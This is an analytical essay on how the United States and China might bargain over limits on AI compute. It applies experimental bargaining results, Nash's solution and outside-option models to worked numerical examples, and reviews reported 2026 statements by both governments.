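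Singling out one of the players did help. In a game studied by Cooper and colleagues (1993), one option paid 600 points to player A and 200 to player B, and the other paid the reverse. Pairs settled on A's preferred option only 19 percent of the time. This rose to 62 percent when A moved first, even though B couldn't see the move, and to 96 percent when A could send a non-binding message. These results strongly support Schelling's idea that a one-sided announcement can settle a matter. However, neither player had spent years promising never to give in.

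Schelling also thought the same hints would work when people could negotiate. Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2014) tested this by giving players 90 seconds to see and respond to each other's claims. The players cared most about not leaving money unclaimed. Among the deals that claimed all the money, they preferred the least unequal one, and position affected only who got the larger share when some inequality was unavoidable. In one lopsided game, the player nearer the valuable discs earned 10 percent more than the other over 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017). In many matches, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one backed down just before time ran out.

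These results favour an equal ceiling over a ratio supported only by precedent, since players who could talk gave equality more weight than suggestive details. But *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* points out that, with very few exceptions, the equal deal also gave the players the most money in total, so choosing it usually required no sacrifice. An equal ceiling of 50 units would require the leader to scrap half of its chips, and players who hated leaving a disc unclaimed might have resisted a deal like that. On the other hand, some people will give up a gain to keep things equal. Bett and colleagues (2016) offered pairs a choice between payoffs of 7 and 6 and payoffs of 6 each, again without communication, and 40 percent chose 6 each.

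It's also hard to know how much people choose equal splits because they expect others to, and how much because they dislike unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers most often offer half, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. A responder who turns down money isn't trying to guess what the other will do, so dislike of unfair offers must explain part of this. The reason matters for a treaty because a follower that just wants a conspicuous stopping point could accept a freeze, while one that would rather have no deal than an unfair one might not.

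### Prior claims pull people away from equality

Proportional limits on compute would give more to the side that already has more. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1992) studied a similar problem with playing cards. They dealt two players four cards each from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, so the players had to pool their cards, and each then separately demanded a share of the money. If the demands added up to more than £10, both players got nothing.

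When each player held two aces, 95 percent demanded £5. When the aces were split three to one, about half of the players on each side still demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded only £2.50, in proportion to what they had contributed. Just 12 percent of those with three aces demanded the proportional £7.50, while another 24 percent demanded £6, a round number between the equal and proportional shares. On these figures, at least one random pairing in six would have failed because the player with one ace demanded half and the player with three demanded more than half.

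In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (a 2003 working paper, published in a journal in 2005), Gächter and Riedl gave the stronger claim a better justification. They had 45 pairs of first-year students in Vienna play two department heads in an imaginary firm. Both took a general knowledge quiz, and the one with more correct answers earned a salary claim of 1,660 points, against 830 for the other. The budget was 2,490 points, worth about €18. It then shrank to 2,050 points for all but one of the pairs, and the students had 15 minutes to agree on how to divide it. If they failed, they received only a fee for turning up.

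The old claims no longer had any force, and both students had the same power to block a deal. But the claims made several divisions look reasonable:

| Rule | Quiz winner | Quiz loser |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| In proportion to the claims | 1,367 | 683 |
| Equal sacrifice of 220 points each | 1,440 | 610 |
| Loser's claim paid in full | 1,220 | 830 |

The equal split gives the loser a raise of 195 points while the firm is cutting its budget. Similarly, an equal ceiling of 50 units of compute would let the follower build while the leader cut.

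Before the talks, each student privately wrote down what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. In earlier experiments with similar open bargaining but no claims, almost all pairs had split the money equally. Here, the claims influenced the opening offers, concessions and final agreements, and the agreements closely followed the students' ideas of fairness. Gächter and Riedl were struck that students with the smaller claim felt obliged to accept a smaller share. When a pair's ideas of fairness conflicted, their talks lasted longer, and this conflict was a major reason why many pairs agreed only at the last minute. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, used a similar game with a reference division of two-thirds to one-third and found that opening proposals, concessions and settlements were much the same under different deadlines.

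Gächter and Riedl's result supports proportional limits only if the follower accepts that the leader earned its position. The students in their experiment had just taken the same quiz under the same rules. American negotiators could say that American companies designed the best chips and paid for the data centres, but Chinese negotiators could reply that export controls stopped China from buying those chips. A follower that thinks those controls partly caused the existing ratio has little reason to feel bound by it.

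### What student experiments can tell us about states

Experiments are good at showing cause and effect. When Roth and Murnighan told the $5 player about both prizes and changed nothing else, agreements moved towards equal money. Nobody can rerun a treaty negotiation with different information. But the students mostly played once, or a few dozen times, against strangers and for a few dollars, and the experimenters paid out exactly what the players had agreed. Governments would have to worry about cheating and about how a bad deal looks at home.

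Focal points are more relevant to governments than the average experiment suggests, partly because governments send delegations. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that groups of two chose the obvious answer more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff differences were small. The players' nationality may also matter. Jackson and Xing (2014) had Americans and Indians choose among three options, one of which paid both players the same. The Indians were more likely to choose an unequal option when the experimenters drew attention to it, while the Americans responded more strongly to hints at the equal option. The experiment included no Chinese players, so it is only a reason not to assume that what is obvious in Washington is obvious in Beijing.

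Real negotiations also involve many issues at once. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler, 2022) found that good agreements depended on letting people trade bundles of issues instead of settling each one separately. A Chinese government might accept a smaller compute limit in exchange for an end to chip export controls. Players in a game with one pile of money can't make that kind of trade.

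Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people still use simple rules when the stakes are higher. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining: Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues found that bargainers favoured offers halfway between the previous two in all seven settings they studied, including used cars, housing and international trade tariffs. But the midpoint depends on how the parties express their offers. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and proposes a limit of 10 for the follower, which wants 100. Halfway between the two limits is 55 units, or a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. If the parties negotiate over ratios instead, halfway between 10 to 1 and 1 to 1 is 5.5 to 1, which gives the follower only about 18 units.

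Robert Sugden, one of the researchers in the disc experiments, suggested to the American Economic Association that focal points might explain why the United States stayed out of Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962. On this account, each tacitly conceded the other's sphere of influence. Both events also fit the simpler explanation that the superpower nearer each crisis had more force available there.

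The most important difference is probably what happens when talks fail. In all of these bargaining games, players who failed to agree both got nothing, or the same small fee. If talks on compute failed, the United States and China would keep racing, and one of them might expect to do much better than the other.

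## How does the option of racing set the terms each side will accept?

A government that can keep racing will refuse any limit that leaves it worse off than the race would. Each side's *fallback* is the outcome it expects without a deal, and the two fallbacks set the ends of the range of limits both will accept. The leader's fallback is presumably better, since it starts ahead. It is less clear whether a better fallback also gets the leader a better deal within that range. Economists have given two main answers, which imply very different limits.

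### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two perfectly rational bargainers should expect to get, given only what each could gain from the possible deals. He measured gains on a scale that also covers gambles. If a man is as happy with a Buick as with an even chance of a Cadillac or nothing, the Buick is worth half a Cadillac to him. This scale suits AI because racing and a deal are both gambles that could end in catastrophe. The scale has no natural zero, so Nash set zero at the outcome without cooperation and counted only gains above it.

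He then made three assumptions about the deal. First, the bargainers never settle on one deal if another would make both of them better off. Second, if both sides are in the same position, they gain equally, which was his way of saying that neither is the better negotiator. Third, if they would pick a deal from a long list, they would also pick it from a shorter list that includes it, since removing deals they weren't going to choose should change nothing.

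Only one rule satisfies all three, the one that Roth and Malouf tested. The bargainers maximise the product of their gains,

$$(u_L-d_L)\times(u_F-d_F)$$

where $u$ is a side's payoff from the deal, $d$ is its fallback, and the letters stand for leader and follower. To prove it, Nash chose units so that the deal with the largest product gave each person a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then give the two a combined gain above 2, because a lottery between that deal and the 1-and-1 deal would have had a larger product. So every available deal lies inside a bigger, symmetrical set in which the gains add up to at most 2. In the bigger set, the first two assumptions select 1 each. The original list is shorter and still contains that deal, so by the third assumption it is the answer there too.

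Nash's rule doesn't always give equal gains. In his example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money, and the swap that satisfies the rule gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each measured on his own scale. But when people divide something they can transfer one for one, like cash, the rule gives each the same gain compared with having no deal.

### A worked example

Suppose a future without an AI catastrophe is worth 1, and the two powers split that value according to their influence over that future. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The numbers below are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate for any of them.

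Racing carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and if it ends safely, the leader has 80 percent of the influence. The leader's fallback is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the follower's is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A deal cuts the risk to 10 percent and gives each side influence equal to its share of the permitted compute. If the leader's share is $s$, the deal is worth $0.9s$ to the leader and $0.9(1-s)$ to the follower.

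Racing is worth 0.48 to the leader and 0.12 to the follower, or 0.60 in total. The deal is worth 0.90, so the surplus is 0.30. The leader needs at least 0.48 of the 0.90, which is 53 percent of the compute, and the follower needs at least 0.12, or 13 percent. Both sides would therefore accept any split that gives the leader between 53 and 87 percent.

Any compute share one side gives up goes to the other, so Nash's bargaining rule splits the surplus equally. Each side gets its payoff from racing plus 0.15, which gives the leader 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63 and the follower 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27. Their limits are therefore in the ratio 70 to 30.

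Several of the formulas that negotiators might consider do badly on these numbers:

| Formula | Leader's share of compute | Leader's payoff (needs 0.48) | Follower's payoff (needs 0.12) | Product of the gains | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 10 to 1, or halving both | 91% | 0.82 | 0.08 | – | Follower |
| 20 extra units each (4 to 1) | 80% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.0144 | Nobody |
| Nash's solution (7 to 3) | 70% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.0225 | Nobody |
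| Ratio of 5 to 3 | 62.5% | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.0179 | Nobody |
| Equal ceiling | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | Leader |

The leader refuses parity and the follower refuses the freeze, which rules out the two simplest formulas. The two sides could still agree on a range of other ratios, but none is an obvious choice. If the leader kept its 100 units of compute from the earlier example, Nash's solution would let the follower build up from 10 units to about 43.

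The follower could complain about this result. An equal division of the surplus more than doubles the follower's payoff but still leaves it at less than half of the leader's, only because the leader would have done better in a race that both want to avoid. Nash would reply that equally skilled bargainers should expect equal gains. If the leader bargained harder or, as in Fearon's model, lost less from delay, it could take more than half of the surplus. With two-thirds of it, the leader would have 76 percent of the compute.

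### How dangerous racing has to be

The refusals depend heavily on the 40 percent. If the risk of racing is $r$, the leader's fallback is $0.8(1-r)$, and an equal ceiling gives it 0.45. The leader accepts parity when

$$0.8(1-r)\le 0.45, \quad\text{so}\quad r\ge 43.75\%.$$

Under a 10 to 1 freeze, the follower gets one-eleventh of the compute, worth about 0.082. Its fallback is worth $0.2(1-r)$, which falls to that level when $r$ reaches about 59 percent. When $r$ is below 43.75 percent, neither parity nor the freeze is acceptable to both sides. Between 43.75 and about 59 percent only parity is, and above that both are. The freeze requires greater danger because the side that has to give way loses a larger share of its influence. The follower would drop from a fifth of the total to an eleventh, a loss of more than half, while parity would take the leader from four-fifths to a half, a loss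 of three-eighths.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Leader's and follower's fallbacks | Acceptable shares for the leader | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 and 0.16 | 71–82% | 77% |
| 40% | 0.48 and 0.12 | 53–87% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.40 and 0.10 | 44–89% | 67% |
| 60% | 0.32 and 0.08 | 36–91% | 63% |
| 80% | 0.16 and 0.04 | 18–96% | 57% |

As the risk that racing ends in catastrophe rises, Nash's solution moves slowly towards parity, reaching it only when catastrophe is certain. At a 60 percent risk, the leader would rather accept an equal ceiling than race, but Nash's solution would still be a split of 63 to 37 in the leader's favour. So a follower can infer from a leader's fear of the race only that the leader would accept equality if it could get nothing better, not that the leader will offer it.

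The terms each side will accept also depend on the risk that remains under a deal. If cheating or weak inspection left a 20 percent risk instead of 10, parity would be worth only 0.40 to the leader, which would refuse it until the risk from racing reached 50 percent. An equal ceiling set at the leader's present level might well be riskier than a freeze, since it allows the follower to build and nearly doubles the world's permitted compute. The calculation above assumes the same 10 percent risk for every formula, so it may overstate parity's value.

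### If racing is only a threat to walk out

The rival answer starts from an objection to how economists use Nash's rule. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) wrote that modellers had often naively used whatever a bargainer could get elsewhere as the fallback in the formula. They analysed bargaining as a sequence of moves and found that this *outside option* should not affect the deal unless the bargainer would actually leave to take it.

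Suppose that the two powers take turns making offers, that neither gets anything while the talks go on, and that delay hurts both equally. If neither could leave the talks, they would divide the 0.90 evenly and get 0.45 each. If either side can walk out and race, the leader would get 0.48 by doing so, which is more than 0.45, so the follower has to raise its offer to 0.48. It doesn't have to offer more, because the leader can't do better by leaving. The leader ends up with 53 percent of the compute and the follower with 47.

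The follower's option of racing, worth 0.12, doesn't affect the terms, because the follower would never leave a deal worth 0.42 to get it. If the risk of racing rose to 50 percent, the leader's option would fall to 0.40, and its threat to leave would no longer be credible either. Under the outside-option rule, the two sides would then agree on parity, as they would whenever the leader would accept parity rather than race. Under Nash's rule, the leader would still get two-thirds.

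Both rules use the same fallbacks, but they differ by 17 points on the leader's share. Which one applies depends on what happens while the two sides are talking. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two models in which bargainers take turns making offers. Bargainers want to settle because they are impatient in the first model, and because the talks may break down in the second. When the pressure to settle is very small, both models lead to Nash's solution, but each requires its own disagreement point. In the first model, that point is what the bargainers receive for as long as they disagree, and in the second it is what they receive if the talks collapse.

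Talks held during a race fit the breakdown model fairly well, because the laboratories keep training while the diplomats talk, and in any month the race might end before there is a treaty. Suppose that after each refused offer the race has a 10 percent chance of ending, either in catastrophe or with the leader dominant, in the proportions used above. Each side then offers just enough that the other would rather accept than wait. The leader gets 70.9 percent of the compute if it makes the first offer and 69.1 percent if the follower does. Both shares approach 70 percent as the chance of an early end shrinks.

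So the 53 to 47 split requires a halt during the talks in which neither side benefits from its chips. A freeze that leaves existing chips running is more likely. If the freeze were as safe as a deal, it would be worth 0.82 to the leader while it lasted, and the leader would have no reason to trade it for a less favourable treaty. The follower could only threaten to start racing again, which is worth 0.12 to it. By the same reasoning as before, it would get a deal worth exactly that, which means 13 percent of the compute. A follower that wants something close to parity should be wary of a temporary freeze with no end date, even though stopping the race during the talks sounds like the condition that favours it.

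The same talks can involve both fallbacks and an outside option. If ordinary racing continues during the talks, it sets the fallbacks, and a crash programme that one side threatens to launch when it walks out is an outside option. A leader would gain nothing by threatening a crash programme unless the programme were worth more to it than the 0.63 it could get by agreeing.

### How each side can change the fallbacks

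Nash's first paper covered only situations in which nobody can affect the other's welfare without consent. Racing breaks that condition, since each side's programme lowers what the other can expect. *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a RAND Corporation paper (Nash, 1950), derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. The published article of the same title (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. Each player first commits to what it will do if there is no deal, and the two threats together determine the fallbacks.

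When the total is fixed, as it is here, Nash's solution gives the leader

$$u_L=\tfrac12\,(0.9+d_L-d_F).$$

The leader's terms depend only on the difference between the two sides' fallbacks, so the leader gains as much from lowering the follower's fallback by 0.01 as from raising its own by 0.01. Export controls on chips can do both, so they could improve the leader's terms even if the leader never intended to finish the race.

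The follower has the same incentive in reverse, and the result is waste. Suppose that either side can spend 0.02 to shift the outcome of a safe race five points in its favour. If only the leader spends, the race would divide influence 85 to 15, and the leader's payoff from the deal rises from 0.63 to 0.66, a net gain of 0.01. If the follower spends as well, the division returns to 80 to 20 and they sign the same treaty as before, each 0.02 worse off. Each still does better by spending, whatever the other does. This can happen even if neither wants a race, as long as both expect to negotiate later. In the outside-option model, the leader would have an even stronger reason to improve its own prospects, because it receives exactly what it could get by leaving. It would gain nothing from hurting the follower's prospects unless its own improved.

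More worryingly, the follower could improve its terms by making the race more dangerous. If it dropped its safety precautions and the risk of racing rose from 40 to 50 percent, its fallback would fall from 0.12 to 0.10. The leader's would fall further, from 0.48 to 0.40, because the leader has more to lose. Nash's solution would then give the follower 0.30 instead of 0.27. The leader, by contrast, would gain from making the race safer. If it could cut the risk to 30 percent, its payoff from a deal would rise from 0.63 to 0.66.

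In Nash's model, the players must carry out their threats if they fail to agree. Governments can usually back down, and a government's threat to be careless with its own AI is hard to believe because that government would also suffer any resulting catastrophe. Actually being careless makes the threat easier to believe, but it also creates extra danger for as long as the talks last.

### Do people bargain this way?

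Experimenters can test these rules by giving players different fallbacks. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), pairs divided a sum of money, knowing what each player would get if they failed to agree. The computer drew the fallbacks at random, between 5 and 45 percent of the sum. Theory predicts that a player will get 50p more from the deal for each £1 added to their own fallback, and 50p less for each £1 added to their opponent's. The players responded only about half that much. Neither practice nor higher stakes, within a moderate range, made much difference. Standard models of self-interested players couldn't account for the result, even when they allowed for dislike of risk, but a simple model of players who care about the other's payoff could.

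No fallback in that experiment exceeded half of the sum, so nobody could lose money by splitting equally. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) allowed fallbacks above half. They had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15p per string, before bargaining over £10. One player in each pair had shorter strings to work on, though nobody told the players so. In 105 of the 440 pairings, one player earned a fallback of more than £5 and would have lost money by splitting equally. Some pairs made one demand each at the same time, while others had two minutes to trade offers.

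| | Single demands, no fallback above half | Single demands, one above half | Open offers, no fallback above half | Open offers, one above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splits, as a share of agreements | 54% | 5% | 42% | 8% |
| Response to fallbacks in agreements, as a share of what theory predicts | 25% | 72% | 68% | 87% |

When offers were open and one side's fallback was worth more than half the total, the response did not differ significantly from the prediction. Many players favored an equal split when it only reduced their gain, but hardly any did when it meant losing money.

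The leader in the worked example crosses the same threshold as the risk from racing rises from 40 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, its fallback is worth 53 percent of the deal, so it would lose by accepting parity, like the player who would lose money by splitting equally. At 50 percent, its fallback is worth 44 percent, so it would still gain from parity, but less than from a larger share. If governments behaved like the Aberdeen players who could trade offers, the leader at 50 percent risk would get about 61 percent of the compute on average instead of the 67 percent that Nash's rule predicts, and many pairs would choose parity. A modest rise in the perceived danger of racing could therefore shift the outcome much more than Nash's smooth formula suggests.

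Face-to-face bargaining can pull people even further towards equality. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one player could take roughly 80 percent of the money without a deal. A substantial number of pairs still split it equally, so the favoured players gave up money they could have had for certain. The two players in each pair sat opposite each other and had to sign a joint record of their agreement.

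Anbarci and Feltovich also point out that setting the fallbacks to zero, as Nash does, may affect what people agree to in practice. They expect that players who received their fallbacks first and then bargained over the remainder would mostly split the remainder equally, which is Nash's solution. The amounts at stake would be the same, but the 50–50 split would apply to the remainder instead of the total. The leader would therefore benefit from describing the talks as a way to share the gains from avoiding a catastrophe, and the follower from describing them as a way to divide permitted compute.

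Evidence on the outside-option rule is mixed. Binmore and colleagues reported in 1989 that it performed well against the conventional use of Nash's solution. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the theoretical predictions, although behaviour shifted in the predicted direction. Bargaining often wasted money, and players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) found that equal division was the most common agreement, but that the outside-option rule came closest to the agreements on average.

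The Aberdeen results with open offers count against the strict version of the rule. Those players earned nothing while they bargained and could end the talks at any time to take their fallbacks, much as in the outside-option model. If only credible threats mattered, fallbacks below half should have had no effect, but they had about two-thirds of the effect that Nash's rule predicts. But the players also received their fallbacks if the two minutes ran out, so the fallback was partly a threat to leave and partly the result of failing to settle, as it would be in talks between rival powers.

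These players all knew both sides' fallbacks, but two governments would have to guess each other's, and they might disagree about who would win the race.

### When influence doesn't follow compute

The weakest assumption in the worked example is that a side with 70 percent of the permitted compute has 70 percent of the influence. The Institute for Progress found that America was only months ahead in AI ability despite a far larger lead in compute, which suggests that each addition of compute improves ability by less. But if a slightly better system could win most of the markets or most of the military advantage, a small lead in compute might bring a very large lead in influence.

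One way to allow for this is to let the ratio of influence equal the ratio of compute raised to some power. If that power is one-half, a side with four times the compute has twice the influence. If it is two, the same side has sixteen times the influence. With the fallbacks still at 0.48 and 0.12, the limits change as follows:

| How influence depends on compute | Acceptable ratios of compute | Nash's solution | Freeze at 10 to 1 |
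|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly (power of one-half) | 1.3 to 1 up to 42 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | Both accept |
| In proportion | 1.1 to 1 up to 6.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | Follower refuses |
| Strongly (power of two) | 1.07 to 1 up to 2.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Follower refuses |

When compute matters less, the follower can tolerate a much larger gap, and even the freeze becomes acceptable. When it matters more, the treaty ratio has to be close to parity. The leader can still accept that ratio because its prospects in the race are the same in every row, and a small advantage in compute is enough to match them when compute is decisive. But a leader that believes compute is decisive may also expect to do better than 80 to 20 in the race, and would then hold out for more.

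Parity fails in all three rows because equal compute brings equal influence, and the leader needs slightly more, at 53 percent. If American firms would keep a small edge at equal compute, through better training methods, stronger chip design or more customers abroad, the leader could accept an equal ceiling even at a 40 percent risk. An American government confident in its companies might therefore be more willing to sign a parity deal than one that thought its whole lead came from having more chips.

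The example also treats influence as the only thing worth having, but both countries would presumably value avoiding a catastrophe even if they had no influence over AI. Suppose that half of the value of a safe future goes to the two countries equally, whatever the limits are, and the other half follows influence. In the original case, with influence in proportion to compute, the leader's fallback becomes 0.39 and the follower's 0.21. Parity still gives the leader 0.45, so it now accepts parity. The freeze gives the follower about 0.27, so it now accepts the freeze. Nash's solution stays at 70 to 30, because the shared half adds the same amount to both sides' payoffs and compute still determines the difference between them.

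Shared stakes of this kind widen the range of acceptable terms without moving Nash's solution, so the conspicuous formulas fall within the range again. But in the example, where half of the value is shared, the follower would sign a treaty that gave it no compute at all, which no Chinese government would do. A government also cares about its security and standing, and it would count a permanent second place as a loss even in a safe world.

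## What if the two sides disagree about who would win the race?

In the worked example, both governments expected a safe race to give the leader 80 percent of the influence over AI and the follower 20. Real governments would each make their own forecast, and both might expect to win. They couldn't both be right, but each would still refuse any treaty worth less to it than what it expected to get from racing.

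### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Keep the same risks as before, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe from racing and 10 percent under a deal. Let $x_L$ and $x_F$ be the shares of influence that the leader and the follower each expect to win for themselves. Racing then looks worth $0.6x_L$ to the leader and $0.6x_F$ to the follower, while a deal has 0.9 to divide. Limits that both would sign exist only if

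$$0.6x_L+0.6x_F\le 0.9, \quad\text{so}\quad x_L+x_F\le 1.5.$$

In this example, the two sides could both be fairly optimistic and still reach a deal. If they agreed about the race, their estimates of their own chances of winning would add up to 100 percent. A leader that gives itself an 80 percent chance could accept the same limits as a follower that gives itself 60 percent, but those limits would have to give the leader between 53 and 60 percent of the compute. The follower would now refuse the 5 to 3 ratio that it accepted when it gave itself only a 20 percent chance. If it gave itself more than 70 percent, no deal would be possible.

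The room for disagreement comes entirely from the danger that a deal removes:

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Most the two forecasts can add up to | Most the follower can expect if the leader expects 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 20% | 1.125 | 32.5% |
| 30% | 1.29 | 49% |
| 40% | 1.50 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.80 | 100% |

In the first row, racing is no riskier than a deal, so there is no surplus. Both sides would accept only a treaty that matches the result they expect from the race, and any optimism on either side rules out even that. At a risk of 55 percent, the two sides' forecasts of winning can add up to 2, so both governments could be certain of winning and still sign. They would then accept only equal limits, since each would need exactly half.

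The two sides may also disagree about how dangerous racing is. Suppose the leader puts the risk of racing at 40 percent, while the follower puts it at 10 percent, the same as under a deal. The follower will then want a share of the compute as large as the share of influence it expects to win by racing. A leader that expects to win 80 percent of the influence can give up at most 47 percent of the compute, so a follower that expects to win half the influence would refuse.

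### Why comparing notes doesn't settle it

If both sides lose by racing, they could in principle show each other their evidence, agree on a forecast and sign a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why rivals often can't do this. War is destructive, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate it.

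The follower in the example gains a lot from looking confident. Nash's solution gives it a payoff of 0.27 if the leader believes the follower expects 20 percent of the influence, and 0.39 if the leader believes the follower expects 60 percent. A follower with poor prospects would therefore make the same claims as one with good prospects, so the leader has little reason to believe either.

A leader that can't tell how strong the follower is may rationally risk a race. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the follower has few chips, in which case a race would end 80 to 20, and a 30 percent chance that the follower has a large hidden stock, in which case it would end 40 to 60. The leader can make one final offer. Either kind of follower would accept an offer worth 0.36, which leaves the leader 0.54. Only the weak kind would accept 0.12. That offer gives the leader 0.78 if the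 follower accepts and a race worth 0.24 if it refuses, or about 0.62 on average. So the leader makes the low offer, and there is a 30 percent chance that the two sides race, although both would have preferred a treaty on the terms of the higher offer. The leader would make the higher offer only if it put the chance of a hidden stock above 44 percent.

Outside estimates of China's chips differ widely. Inspectors could narrow the range, but a government can lose some advantages by revealing them. Fearon's example was the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japanese planners thought they had an even chance if they attacked at once. Japan could not prove its strength without revealing the plan that its chances depended on. A laboratory with a much better training method would have a similar problem, because showing the method to the other side would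 let them copy it.

The two sides could disagree about who would win even if both reasoned well and hid nothing, because nobody has watched a race like this end and the public evidence supports more than one forecast. An American official can emphasize the Institute for Progress's estimate of a 16 to 1 lead in training compute, while a Chinese official emphasizes its finding that the best Chinese systems are only months behind. Full disclosure would not resolve their disagreement. Fearon argued that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same forecast, so any lasting disagreement must come from secrets or poor reasoning, but that seems too strict for AI.

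The two sides may find it easier to agree on how dangerous the race is than on who would win it, and agreeing on the danger would help just as much. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, no deal is possible when both put the risk at 40 percent, but one is possible when both put it at 44 percent. The leader has some reason to play down the danger, since a safer race is worth more to it, but accidents are still harder to dispute than forecasts.

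### What Washington and Beijing have said

By late November 2026, neither government had proposed a numerical limit on compute or anything else in AI. They had agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), citing the White House fact sheet, reports that they also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November.

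As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was leading China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that the side in the lead doesn't open its work to the other side. Three days later he said that the race would have a winner and a loser and perhaps no second place, the Russian news agency Prime reported. In the terms of the example, he forecast close to 100 percent for the winner, and he thinks his side is winning.

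China has not offered to slow down either, though its objections have mostly been to the terms. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown with Chinese cooperation and for continued limits on chip sales to China, meant to keep the American lead. Two days later a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes the state-run Global Times, which dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Guo did not say in his statement whether China would accept a slower pace under other conditions.

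Bessent restated the American position on 10 November, before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. He expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Reuters report of the speech, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), mentions no commitment to slow down. Elsewhere he has been blunter: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

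At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the two sides reached one new understanding, that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The broadcaster VOA noted that neither side put it in a written statement. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Fox News afterwards that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In a speech on the same trip, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

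These statements are weak evidence of what either government privately expects. A president who wants good terms would claim a commanding lead whether or not he had one, and say he was in no hurry to sign. But the statements make a treaty harder to sign later, because a leader who has told voters that there is no second place will struggle to defend a deal that allows the other side to catch up.

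### Do export controls bring a deal closer?

Some supporters of American export controls see them as leverage. If China can't buy the best chips, it should expect less from a race and be more willing to accept a deal, even one that leaves it behind. Under Nash's solution, this works whenever both sides agree on the effect of the controls.

If the two sides disagree about who would win, controls on chip sales can make a deal impossible. Suppose that before the controls the leader expects to end up with 70 percent of the influence and the follower expects to end up with 50. Both would sign any limits that give the leader between 47 and 67 percent of the compute, which includes an equal ceiling. The leader then restricts chip sales and raises its forecast to 90 percent, while the follower trusts its own chipmakers and lowers its forecast only to 45. The range is now 60 to 70 percent, which is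 half as wide and no longer includes an equal ceiling. If the follower's forecast then rises above 60 percent, no limits are acceptable to both.

So the controls bring a deal closer only if they lower the follower's expectations by at least as much as they raise the leader's. There are reasons to doubt that they do. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. NDTV Profit quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, as saying that China would never let any country dominate AI. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but anyone who believes him would concede little to escape the race.

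China also seems to be betting on its own chip industry, because it is turning down chips it could buy. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for it because China is trying to build its own. He took this as a sign of weakness and put China "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may well be right about the chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. But as long as China is betting on its own industry, that will affect what it is willing to sign.

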